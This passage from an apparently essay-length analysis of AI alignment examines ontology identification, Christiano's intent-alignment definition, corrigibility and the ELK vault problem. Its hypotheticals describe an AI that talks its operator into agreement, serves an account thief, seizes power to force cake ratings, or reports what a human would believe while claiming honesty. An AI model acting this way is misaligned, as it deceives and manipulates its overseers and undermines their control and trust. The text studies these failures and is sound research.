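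Such a map would presumably match carbon-13 to the old "carbon", since the two behave almost identically, and would therefore favour the six-proton rule. That answer is definite and often sensible, but it only identifies which new thing behaves most like the old one, and a jeweller who turns down carbon-14 is not mistaken about how it behaves.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The searches for the corridor ended at several different solutions, and the table shows the best one.

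It is also doubtful that one method could handle every case. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the name "ontology identification problem" covers problems of very different difficulty. Sometimes the new model is more detailed than the old one, as when subatomic physics replaced atomic theory. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the setting changes, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and a grave insult in another. Sometimes the goal turns out to have no object, as when someone sets out to find a sister who doesn't exist. An AI that points rudely lacks knowledge that any local could supply, so "competence" suits that error well. It suits the search for the sister less well, because no amount of knowledge or skill will find her.

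### Values as variables in a person's model

De Blanc's agent translates between its own earlier and later models, whereas A has to translate from H's model into its own. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this difficulty is inherent in what it means for a person to want something. People mostly care about latent variables in their models of the world, which they infer instead of observing directly, as when we see light and infer trees. We also want people we will never meet to actually be happy, not merely to seem so to us. But "happiness" and "people" are variables in our models, and the world may not contain anything that matches them.

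Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI that plans with the person's model will make bad predictions, but the person's wish refers to nothing in the AI's own, better model. Wentworth called this a "rock and a hard place". Improving the AI's model doesn't solve the problem, because the faulty variable is in the human's model, which the designers can't choose.

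Some concepts, such as "tree", are unlike "ghost". Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tells you something about the others. Wentworth wanted to know when a variable in one model corresponds to something in the world or in another model, and what it corresponds to.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when translation between two agents' latent variables is guaranteed. Suppose the agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. One agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, if and only if each part alone is enough to determine that variable. Each part must be enough because the other agent might use that part itself as its latent variable.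 Temperature is the standard example. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium share a temperature, which can be measured in either region, and once you know it, the details of one region provide no more information about the other. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

This helps with many ordinary words, and Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that people and neural networks already converge on many of the same concepts. It helps less with H's diamond. The guarantee covers only what H and A predict alike, and H's model gives the wrong weight for a carbon-13 stone. The problem would remain even if H's predictions improved until they matched A's. Two chips from a manufactured stone share an isotope as well as a substance, so a variable that accounts for everything they share has to include the isotope. From that variable, A can work out whether the stone is diamond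 under the six-proton rule and whether it is under the carbon-12 rule, but the theorem doesn't determine which of these H means by "diamond". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to do the "hard work" of matching words to variables.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) also complains that this line of research keeps returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely deals with friendship or goodness. One reader doubted that the theory covers even "chair", because stools, rocking chairs and airline seats are united by the fact that a person can sit on them. The gardener's "weed" raises the same doubt.

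A post on the forum LessWrong uses these ideas to rewrite Christiano's definition. It objects that A can never be trying to do precisely what H wants, because H's wants and A's aims are expressed in different ontologies. It therefore uses three concepts: the one H values, the one A optimises for, and a third defined over a complete description of the universe. A is partially aligned with H if the third concept is a "faithful translation" of H's concept and keeps matching A's concept even when A optimises hard. A is fully aligned if this holds for everything H values and A shares H's priorities.

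The change affects whether A counts as aligned. Suppose A sincerely adopts the six-proton rule, but the faithful translation of H's "diamond" is the carbon-12 rule. A is aligned but mistaken on Christiano's definition, whereas on the rewritten one it isn't aligned, at least as far as diamond goes, because what it optimises for doesn't match what H values. The rewritten definition thus treats translation as part of alignment, but the post doesn't define "faithful translation". It does rule out the most obvious candidate, the set of all situations in which H would believe there was diamond, because that set would include convincing fakes. Without some account of faithfulness, nobody can use the definition to say whether A is aligned when it picks the six-proton rule.

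A defender of Christiano might expect the gap to close as AI improves. One reader of Wentworth's post similarly argued that a very capable AI will understand perfectly well what people mean by English words. Another replied that this confuses two abilities that were separate in the gardener's "weed" example: predicting how people use a word, and linking the word to the things they mean by it. The reply left open whether an AI that keeps improving at prediction would eventually make that link. An A that predicts H perfectly knows how H would answer any question about any stone, whatever order the explanations are given in. A could still be wrong about what H means by "diamond" if there is more to that meaning than how H would answer.

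### Is there a fact for A to miss?

Hilary Putnam argued that what our words mean depends partly on the world. In a 1975 thought experiment, he imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical other than H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam held that they were still talking about different things, because each group used the word for whatever was the same stuff as the liquid around them. If he is right, H's "carbon" referred to whatever the atoms in mined diamonds really were, long before H could have said what that was. A could discover the right translation by studying diamonds. An A that got it wrong would lack knowledge, so its failure could fairly be called one of competence.

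But the atoms in mined diamonds count as the same stuff as carbon-13 if we go by the number of protons, and as different stuff if we go by the number of neutrons. Chemists kept one name for all the isotopes because they behave so similarly in chemical reactions. Someone building a reactor has good reason to group nuclei differently. Putnam himself accepted that the properties that matter depend on the speakers' interests. His theory can rule out the fakes, but A has to go back to facts about H to choose between the six-proton rule and the carbon-12 rule.

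One could then say that the right translation is the one H would settle on after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. That is a fact about H that A could in principle predict, so missing it would again be a failure of competence. This will often be correct. For example, H would surely accept mined diamonds and reject glass, whatever order A explained things in. But if H's verdict on carbon-14 depends on what A mentions first, H could reach either of two answers after reflection, and this view gives no reason to prefer one.

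Quine went further and denied that there is always a right translation. In 1960 he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing can't distinguish these, because wherever one is present, so are the others. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't help either, since the linguist first has to translate "same". Quine concluded that rival schemes of translation could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no further fact to make one of them correct. (Wentworth and Lorell begin from a related claim of his, that models with different internal structures can make the same predictions.) If Quine is right, an A that predicts H perfectly has nothing left to learn about what H means. Choosing either of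 two schemes that both fit would not be an error, so it could not be a competence failure.

Quine's argument is contested, and it is less of a problem for the classification than it seems. It applies just as much when one person interprets another, yet we still call some interpreters better than others, because most bad translations clash with something the speakers would say. When two schemes fit everything the speakers would say, it seldom matters which one A adopts. A will bring back a rabbit under either scheme if asked to fetch a gavagai. It should also act the same way under either if asked for as many as possible, provided it translates the words for counting by the same scheme as "gavagai".

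Carbon-14 is a more ordinary case and a more troublesome one. The rules give different answers about which stones to make, and H's own responses conflict. Part of A's task is a matter of competence: A can learn that mined stones count as diamonds, that fakes don't, and that H has no settled view about carbon-14. If A doesn't notice that the question is open and makes a large stock of radioactive diamond, it has missed a fact about H, and Christiano's label is right. But if A knows the question is open and still has to pick a rule, perhaps because H can't be reached, neither choice would be a mistake about what H wants or show that A is working against H. A then fits neither of the classification's categories, "aligned but mistaken" and "misaligned".

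Usually A could ask. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport defends the view that people whose concepts differ can still understand one another by negotiating what their words mean. He is answering the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who argued that if the meaning of each word depends on a person's whole network of concepts, no two people could ever understand each other. H and A might negotiate too. They could talk about isotopes until H decides that radioactive stones don't count. After that, there would be a fact about H's wishes that A could get right or wrong.

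For this, A has to be able to find H. Arbital warns that if A's idea of its programmers was itself written in terms of basic carbon atoms, A may not know whom to ask once it believes in quantum fields. The unsigned comment replies that A can relearn what a programmer is the way it first did, which seems a strong answer here. The order in which A explains the change to H is a harder problem. A has to mention either the bonds or the radioactivity first, and it can predict which answer each order will produce. A can't choose the order by trying to do what H wants, because what H wants depends on the order.

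## The assistant with a different concept of "what the operator wants"

In the examples so far, A has been wrong about fruit, weeds or carbon but right about its job, which is to do what H wants. An AI can also have the wrong concept of the job. Suppose A sincerely pursues "what H wants", but its concept of that is "what H would say yes to when asked". H's yes counts even if A had to talk H into it.

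On the fruit errand, this A knows that H prefers oranges, that the nearest shop sells only apples, and that H would agree to apples after a ten-minute talk about the pesticides on oranges. Under A's concept, both oranges and apples count as what H wants. A gives the talk, H agrees, and A buys the apples. If asked, A will say, without lying, that it bought what H wanted.

### An error inside the description

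Christiano's de dicto formula was that A tries that [for some x, H wants x and A does x]. The assistant who buys apples by mistake has this aim and is wrong only about x, so it counts as aligned. The persuader has another aim:

- A tries that [for some x, H would say yes to x and A does x].

The persuader has filled in x correctly, since H does say yes to apples. It has no false belief about fruit, which the definition would allow an aligned A to have. The fault is in the condition that x has to meet, which is part of the aim. An A with a different condition inside the brackets is trying to do something else, even if it describes its aim in the same words, so it fails the de dicto test. It also fails the de re test, because H wants oranges and A isn't trying to buy any.

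More information doesn't help either. The persuader knew from the start that H prefers oranges, and everything else it learns about H makes it better at getting H to agree. If H complains the next day, for example, the persuader learns that H's agreement didn't last, and it may prepare a more persuasive talk.

Christiano's text allows for this verdict. He says that fixing an AI's moral and psychological errors isn't part of alignment, except where it is part of getting the AI to try to do what H wants, de dicto. He also calls the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and counts clarifying it and putting it in a form an AI can use as part of the alignment problem. So his definition doesn't treat every mismatch of concepts as a competence failure. A can still be aligned if its concept of carbon differs from H's, but it may not be if its concept of wanting differs.

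I say "may" is needed here because A could have the right concept and a bad theory of it.

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong about what the word covers. Burge held that he still has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some ailment of his own definition. When the doctor corrects him, he gives the belief up. By the same reasoning, suppose A thinks that wanting something is just being ready to say yes to it. If A drops this theory on learning that people mean something else, it was trying to do what H wants all along. Its mistake was about psychology, so "competence failure" fits. If A understands the explanation and keeps trying to get H to say yes, it was pursuing something else, even though it may have behaved identically before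 the explanation.

### How an AI could learn the wrong concept

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) gives a reason to expect such errors. Suppose engineers use labelled examples to teach an AI to build bridges. If the AI judges success by what its camera shows, it can meet that standard by playing the camera a video of a bridge. The engineers can instead have it learn a model of the physical world, and then learn which states of that model count as building a bridge. It should now reject the video because no bridge gets built. But the AI could also conclude that "building a bridge" means the situations that people recorded and labelled that way for its training. This hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. The engineers can't refute it with a counterexample, because they would have to label the same example both positive and negative.

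Something similar can happen if H trains A by saying yes and no. A learner that looks only for the best fit will learn "what H says yes to" instead of "what H wants", because the first concept fits every answer H gives, including those H got wrong through haste or ignorance. Demski suggests also asking people to judge made-up cases, including some set in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. H could describe a man who agreed to buy a car because the salesman wore him down, and tell A that the man didn't want it. That would separate the two concepts, as long as A and H understand the story the same way. Demski warns that the method also requires the AI to explain its learned models in terms people can follow, which is itself a hard problem.

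A more direct remedy for persuasion is for the AI to judge each plan by what H thinks of it now. Steven Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), follows Demski in contrasting this with planning to win H's approval later, which gives the AI a reason to brainwash H, since the brainwashed H will approve. An AI that uses H's current judgment has no such reason, because the present H would be horrified. Byrnes finds the same reliance on current judgment in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but wouldn't trick Hugh into thinking he is honest to get it, because the Hugh he imagines while planning is appalled by the trick. In the same way, A could consider what H, before hearing about pesticides, would think of a plan to deliver the talk. H would object, so A would go and find oranges instead.

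Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe design. H can't review every plan, so A has to consult a learned stand-in, whose judgments may differ from the real H's. The present H may also know too little to judge some plans, such as one that involves unfamiliar physics. One commenter asked what would correct an imagined approver whose judgments had drifted from what is actually good.

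*Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* proposes instructing an AI to do what a given person would have wanted, after careful thought and before superintelligent AI existed. A cannot have talked that person into anything. But A would still take "wanted" to mean "would have said yes to", so choosing the person more carefully doesn't correct A's concept of wanting.

### Whoever controls the account

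The description also mentions H. Suppose A's concept of its operator is "whoever controls the account". On most days that is H. Then a thief steals the password, logs in and asks A to forward the company's contracts.

An assistant with the ordinary concept of an operator might believe that the thief is H. That is a false belief about who is typing, and the assistant will stop as soon as it learns of the theft. But A doesn't need any false belief to forward the contracts. It may notice the unfamiliar writing style and correctly infer that somebody else has taken over. It then serves that person, because its aim is:

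- A tries that [for some x, whoever controls the account wants x and A does x].

A perfect concept of wanting would only make this A better at serving the thief. In the table, the two assistants in each pair do the same thing for different reasons.

| What A does | Why | Does learning the facts stop it? | On Christiano's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys apples | It thinks H prefers them | Yes | Aligned but mistaken |
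| Buys apples | It has talked H into a yes | No | Not aligned |
| Obeys the thief | It thinks the thief is H | Yes | Aligned but mistaken |
| Obeys the thief | The thief now controls the account | No | Not aligned with H |

Tying A to one particular person wouldn't give the right concept either. If H sells the company, the buyer should become the operator, and if H goes on leave, a deputy may. The right description is closer to "the person entitled to direct A", which depends on contracts, law and H's own decisions. Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) asks how an AI can tell its operator from an impostor, settle conflicting instructions from a group, and know who takes over if the operator dies or someone compromises the account. Herd treats these as practical problems of security and control, and isn't sure how severe they are. He worries more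 about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do things it should refuse), because training that stresses obedience may also make a model obey strangers.

Christiano argued that alignment loses its meaning when an assistant can't recognise H. He was discussing very weak systems, but the point also applies to a capable A that has no concept of H apart from the account. One could say that such an A is aligned with whoever is logged in, and that whether it is aligned with H has no clear answer. If A can tell H from the thief and serves the thief anyway, it isn't aligned with H, and "aligned but mistaken" is the wrong label in both cases.

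*Against Muddling Through*, a 2025 series of posts on LessWrong, poses a dilemma about a disgruntled programmer who hijacks the official channel for instructions. If the AI ignores the programmer, it must have another way of finding out what its developers intend, which they may find harder to inspect. *Against Muddling Through* argues that if the AI obeys, it either can't recognise a hijacking or cares only about the instructions it receives. These are the last two rows of the table.

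### Errors that shrink

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), which came out before his definition, answers worries of this kind. It argues that an AI needs only a roughly correct grasp of H's preferences, provided it helps H to improve that grasp. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted copy of H's preferences will pass the distortion on. But a corrigible AI wants its successors to share H's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that H would like the approximation to get better. Corrigible AIs that start with different errors will therefore move towards the same place, and Christiano calls the region they start from a "broad basin of attraction". He compares such an AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

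Christiano also thinks it is easy to start close enough. A doesn't need a subtle model of H to predict that H wants a robot to turn off when H presses the off button, or that H doesn't want to hear lies. If A is considering an action because it would manipulate H, A can easily predict that H will object. Yudkowsky had suggested that such judgments seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that, for any kind of mind, recognising that a plan misleads someone is easier than devising the plan.

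A small calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose A's concept gives the wrong verdict in a share e of cases, and each round of H's corrections removes 30% of the errors. A interprets these corrections with its present concept, so it misreads some of them and makes new errors. The number of corrections and the chance of misreading each one both rise with e, so let the new errors be 0.6e². After one round, the share is:

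e′ = 0.7e + 0.6e²

Errors shrink if the share e starts below 50% and grow if it starts above. After four rounds, a share of 20% falls to about 8%, while a share of 60% rises to 89%. These figures are invented, but they show how an AI could need a fairly good concept of what the operator wants without needing an exact one.

The persuader's problem is with the 30%, which stands for errors that H notices and reports. If H now believes that apples are the better choice, H has nothing to report. A kind of error that H never corrects won't shrink, however small it was at first.

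Christiano's argument applies to an AI that defers because H wants it to. He says that if the AI defers only as a means to long-term goals it thinks it shares with H, a slight difference in those goals can turn the two into adversaries. Similarly, a learner in one formal model stops deferring when its assumptions exclude the truth. Christiano grants that an AI that learns corrigibility from examples may lose it in unfamiliar situations.

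Potham (2025) restates the reply for today's large models. Engineers would build a model whose goal is to increase its principal's (here, the operator's) ability to understand, guide, change and control it, rather than try to specify values perfectly in advance. The account problem remains, because a model that counts the thief as its principal will help the thief control it.

### Armstrong's valet

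Stuart Armstrong argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, and that it adds little once someone has done so. His example is a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. A good valet would pick a representative selection, or ask the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on.

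Armstrong then considers harder versions of the case. In one, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't obvious whether the valet should coax him. In a second version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a false picture of what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was, so "the operator" is ambiguous even when there is only one person. In a third, the billionaire wants to give to charity, has vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. Whatever the valet emphasises, such as administrative costs or animal welfare, will shape what the billionaire comes to value.

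Armstrong argues that teaching an AI to avoid a list of forbidden methods, such as threats and slanted information, is pointless if the AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. We would have to judge the AI by comparing what H ends up believing and valuing with some ideal version of that outcome. That comparison requires an account of H's true values, or at least of an acceptable range of values, and an AI with that account could act on it directly.

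Christiano replied in the comments that it doesn't matter whether the conversation is pleasant. If someone asked him whether he wanted his AI to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it said it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it that it had misunderstood and should be more careful about influencing him, and a corrigible AI would change its behaviour. To carry on, an AI would have to lie, and then keep lying to make its answers consistent, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong was not convinced that the questions would expose manipulation, because the valet could truthfully say that he was doing his best to help his employer write his will.

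Christiano has the stronger argument in the persuader case. H doesn't need a theory of human values to say, before the talk, that he or she would rather not be persuaded. An A that, like Burge's patient, treats its concept of wanting as provisional can learn from that. The charity case is harder because the billionaire has asked for influence but has no settled view of what kind. Another commenter thought the valet's motives could still determine whether he is corrigible. On this view, a valet who stresses administrative costs because he has noticed that his employer is frugal is corrigible, but one who does so to make comparing charities easier for himself isn't. This test rules out some bad reasons, but the valet could still choose among several well-meant lessons that may lead to different values.

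Christiano also said that the current H had to be the judge, since otherwise there would be no basin of attraction. A commenter objected that the basin then moves as H changes, and that the AI can influence where it goes. An honest AI with a biased view of moral philosophy might answer every question truthfully and still convince H of something false, after which nothing would pull the AI back towards H's earlier belief. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people reflect in the way they want, and didn't expect it to remove the possibility of moral error.

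Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) takes the objection further. H's values may be distorted too, for example because H gives too much weight to a current ideology or chooses advisers who never disagree. If people can be wrong about their values, an AI that converges on H's present preferences is safe only if H and the AI together converge on H's true values. Dai pointed out that if they do, an AI that tries to learn those values directly might also recover from its early errors, and corrigibility would lose much of its special advantage. In a more extreme version of the persuader case, one commenter imagined an AI that defines corrigibility as doing what humans say, and installs a control system in every surviving human to make them ask for paperclips. The commenter allowed that this AI might lie well outside the basin, since almost anyone would have rejected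 the plan beforehand.

Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to weaker forms of corrigibility, which he thought could be useful while researchers worked on something better. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality, and the first condition on Nayebi's list is that the AI willingly shuts down when someone presses the button. A can meet that condition without any concept of what H wants. But A can't learn what "wants" means from the button, and H has no reason to press it if H is happy with the apples.

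### Does H have an intent to follow?

The charity case suggests that, more generally, "what H wants" may often describe nothing. *Against Muddling Through* argues that intent alignment seems incoherent because people and institutions have no single intent. Every instruction is ambiguous, so the AI has to use its own judgment or ask, and the answer will contain new ambiguities. Instructions also conflict, as when a developer wants code that is both fast and easy to maintain. A safe AI would even have to refuse some requests that it understood perfectly, because the developers would regret the results. On this argument, an AI would eventually do something its developers didn't want unless it handled all this well enough to carry out something like their coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

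In a reply under the post, Herd agreed about the long term. He thought people have few long-term intentions, so an AI could follow one only where someone had formed it. He used "intent alignment" more narrowly, to mean following instructions as the person who gave them meant them. He considered that coherent, though not free of problems. The series author answered that short-term intentions have the same problem, and returned to the example of the programmer who hijacks the channel.

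Herd's reply works for many ordinary requests. The developer who asked for pagination meant page links, whatever their broader goals were. The hijacking shows that A also needs the right concept of "the operator", but it doesn't show that the operator's intentions are incoherent. The reply helps less in the billionaire's case, because the billionaire has formed no intention about which values to learn. The reply also depends on A's concept of "meant". The persuader could interpret "meant" as "what H would agree to having meant", and then talk H into agreeing. H would find this easier to catch, because the instruction was on record before the persuasion began.

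People also disagree about how much an instruction implies. A commenter on Herd's essay suggested that the real target is to do what H's values imply that H means, and that an AI which did this perfectly would function as if it had those values. The reply accepted that this brings back the hard problems. But an AI that follows instructions imperfectly can still ask H what a word was supposed to cover, and H can answer in as much detail as H likes.

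### Aiming at anything at all

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks most of the alignment problem lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and much less of it in choosing the goal. By default, he expects the first such minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no separate goal for engineers to set, and their eventual behaviour to depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. The diamond maximiser was partly meant to draw attention to this difficulty. People often respond by proposing training that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but Soares wants to know how to build a mind that cleanly pursues one thing.

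If he is right, the persuader is unrealistically simple because it has only one aim. A real system might seek H's agreement in some situations, follow H's literal words in others and try to score highly in tests, so no single formula would describe what it was trying to do. H might correct the system's concept of wanting in conversation and then find that it still used the old one when writing code.

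Soares expects a mind of this sort to have settled on something like a single goal by the time it is strongly superintelligent. A commenter under his post imagined an AI that tries to make watery stuff, discovers that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or the heavier isotope deuterium, and decides after reflection to make only heavy water. The AI may have changed its goal, or kept the goal and changed its beliefs about what the goal refers to. The commenter thought this distinction might be arbitrary, since the AI would probably behave the same way in either case.

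The distinction does matter for Christiano's classification, though. Suppose A begins with a muddled idea of what H wants and comes to treat H's saying yes as what H wants. A has become misaligned if its goal changed, but it is aligned and mistaken if it kept its goal and formed a false belief about what wanting is. H could find out which happened by explaining the error and seeing whether A gives it up, as the doctor did with the patient. But Soares expects that by the time an AI has resolved its confusion in this way, it will no longer let anyone change its goal.

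## The vault guard that reports what a person would believe

An AI that only answers questions has to translate too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for any person to operate it well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates it. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

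The AI's predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and produces the footage that would follow. Some sequences lead to perfect footage of a diamond because they put a fake on the pedestal or a screen in front of the camera. To predict that footage, the predictor's calculations must include the fact that the real diamond will be gone. H sees only the footage, so H can't tell that the diamond is gone. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

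Their alternative is to add a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" H can grade the answers only where H is sure what happened, for example when a much weaker AI runs the vault and its tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about tampering that H could never detect.

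### Two networks for one vault

To see what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and H both model the vault with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, calculates the probabilities of the other variables' values, and reads off its prediction of the later footage. H watches all the footage, infers values for a different set of variables, and answers questions from those. Real AI systems are much messier, but the researchers want a training method that works however an AI thinks, so they reject any method that fails even in this simple case.

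In their example, the predictor has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is there. H has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translation goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of H's values covers that position, and sets H's variable to that value.

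Suppose the vault fills the space from (0, 0, 0) to (10, 8, 3), in metres. A diamond at (4, 3, 1) is inside it, while one at (60, 20, 1) might be in a robber's pack. A pack has no fixed coordinates, so the translation must also check the neighbouring positions. If the robber is still in the vault with the diamond in the pack, two of H's options apply, and the coordinates don't determine which one H would choose. The predictor will also usually be unsure where the diamond is, so the translation has to add up probabilities. If the positions inside the vault have a combined probability of 1%, the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" should be no.

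A reporter that works this way is a direct translator. Another kind, which Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what H would conclude from them. The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | H's own answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
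|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| It stays, but glare hides it | What looks like an empty pedestal | No | Yes | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from H's labels. If H labels only cases like those in the first two rows, both reporters match every label, so their losses are equal and the data doesn't favour the translator. Suppose instead that H labels 10,000 cases and gets 50 wrong because of glare. The translator's answers differ from H's labels in those 50 cases and the simulator's never do, so training will favour the simulator.

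This happens only if H's errors follow a pattern. If H had pressed the wrong key 50 times at random, the simulator couldn't have predicted those labels either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. When the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under any change in its environment will simulate the evaluator. With perfect labels, this is no longer certain, but training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data and the method has no preference among equally capable agents. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this.

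Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so a simulator can arise even when nobody needs to translate between ontologies. A mismatch makes a simulator harder to avoid. Rewarding simple reporters could favor a translator if its dictionary is shorter than the simulator's model of how H thinks. But the size of that model depends only on H's network, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor's network. If the predictor describes the vault in terms of atoms or fields, the dictionary could be longer than the model of H.

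Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one by Sam Marks, in which a thief puts up a screen faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". Engineers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. The organisation's counterexample was a predictor that stores its model of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes what it represents, so an honest translator's answers would jump too. The other main families of proposals also had counterexamples.

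### What kind of failure is the simulator?

The simulator has access to the same facts about the vault as the translator, because both can draw on the predictor's calculations, but it doesn't use the part about the diamond. It may also understand H's language. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the AI understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the AI has worked out that it is wrong. The assistant that bought apples would have bought oranges if it had known what H preferred. Here the system already has the relevant knowledge, so "competence failure" is a poor description.

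"Misalignment", in the sense of an AI that plots against its operator, doesn't fit well either. Training rewarded answers that match H's, and the simulator gives such answers whether or not they help a thief. In the glare case, it raises a false alarm. H asked where the diamond is, but the simulator reports what H would conclude from the footage.

A defender of Christiano's definition could call this one more misreading. A new employee might honestly think that the boss wants his or her own view confirmed, and would stop on learning otherwise. But H can't find out whether the simulator is like that employee by talking to it, because it answers every question with what H would believe. If H trusts the simulator and asks, "Are you telling me where the diamond is, or what I would believe?", it will say that it is telling H where the diamond is.

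H could use labels instead. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the footage, knowing exactly what happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws, while the watcher thinks of only three others and finds nothing wrong. A simulator of the watcher would then get the label wrong. But training could produce a simulator that draws the best conclusions anyone could reach with human concepts. It would catch every trick a human operator could devise but miss a theft that depends on physics no human knows.

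Friedl and colleagues classify the simulator as goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They conclude that such a failure is "not just a capability failure". They also define an honest answer as the one the AI itself finds most probable. By this definition, a referee who makes a wrong call because he trusted a linesman who is right 99% of the time is honest but mistaken. The simulator in the screen case is dishonest, though nobody taught it to deceive.

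Their definition of a goal depends only on which behaviour would be optimal for it, so it can apply to a system that isn't trying to do anything in the ordinary sense. Christiano's definition of alignment needs an AI that tries. A reporter on its own may be little more than a rule for turning numbers into words, and then neither "aligned" nor "misaligned" says much about it. The whole vault system is easier to classify. It searches for a plan and accepts one if the reporter's answers satisfy H. With a simulator as its reporter, the system has this aim:

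- A tries that [H would believe the diamond is safe].

H wants the diamond to be safe. As with the assistant who talked H into accepting apples, the error is in what the system aims for, so the system isn't aligned by Christiano's definition. This can happen without any part of the system wanting to deceive.

### Are Christiano's two positions consistent?

Christiano defined alignment so that honest misreadings don't count against it. Three years later, he focused his research on translating between world models. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It notes that this is closely related to ontology identification and calls the problem "central to alignment".

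The positions are consistent because each concerns a mismatch of concepts at a different point. The definition applies to an AI that already aims to do what H wants. If such an AI picks the wrong rule for "carbon", it is aligned but mistaken. The 2021 work is about how engineers could give an AI that aim. To do so, they must reward what H wants, not just what looks good to H, which requires knowing what the AI's plans would actually do.

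Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI called Cakey, which engineers train only to make delicious cakes. It seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten. The researchers would like to extract what Cakey has learned about the world without training Cakey itself, and let people use that knowledge to judge possible futures. But people can't use a model of the world this way unless they can find the parts that represent "people" and "alive". The researchers think finding those parts is much of the difficulty of the plan.

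Christiano and colleagues also restrict the problem in a way that suits the 2018 definition. They leave out border cases and confused concepts. Suppose people who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, question an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests come down with influenza after a party, the AI should ideally answer that there was miasma, because something real produces the pattern these people call miasma, but if someone poisoned the guests, it should answer that there wasn't. Christiano and colleagues would never count a wrong answer here as a decisive failure, since the human concept is too poor to settle which answer is right. An honest AI's difficulty with carbon-14 falls outside their problem for a similar reason.

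The term "competence failure" can mislead here, because people expect competence to improve as AI does, and in the vault greater ability may make the problem worse. A better predictor can have a larger network that is harder to translate, and a better planner can find tampering that is harder to see. Christiano's later work gives good reason not to assume that ordinary progress will solve the translation problem.

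### Answers that are true under some interpretation

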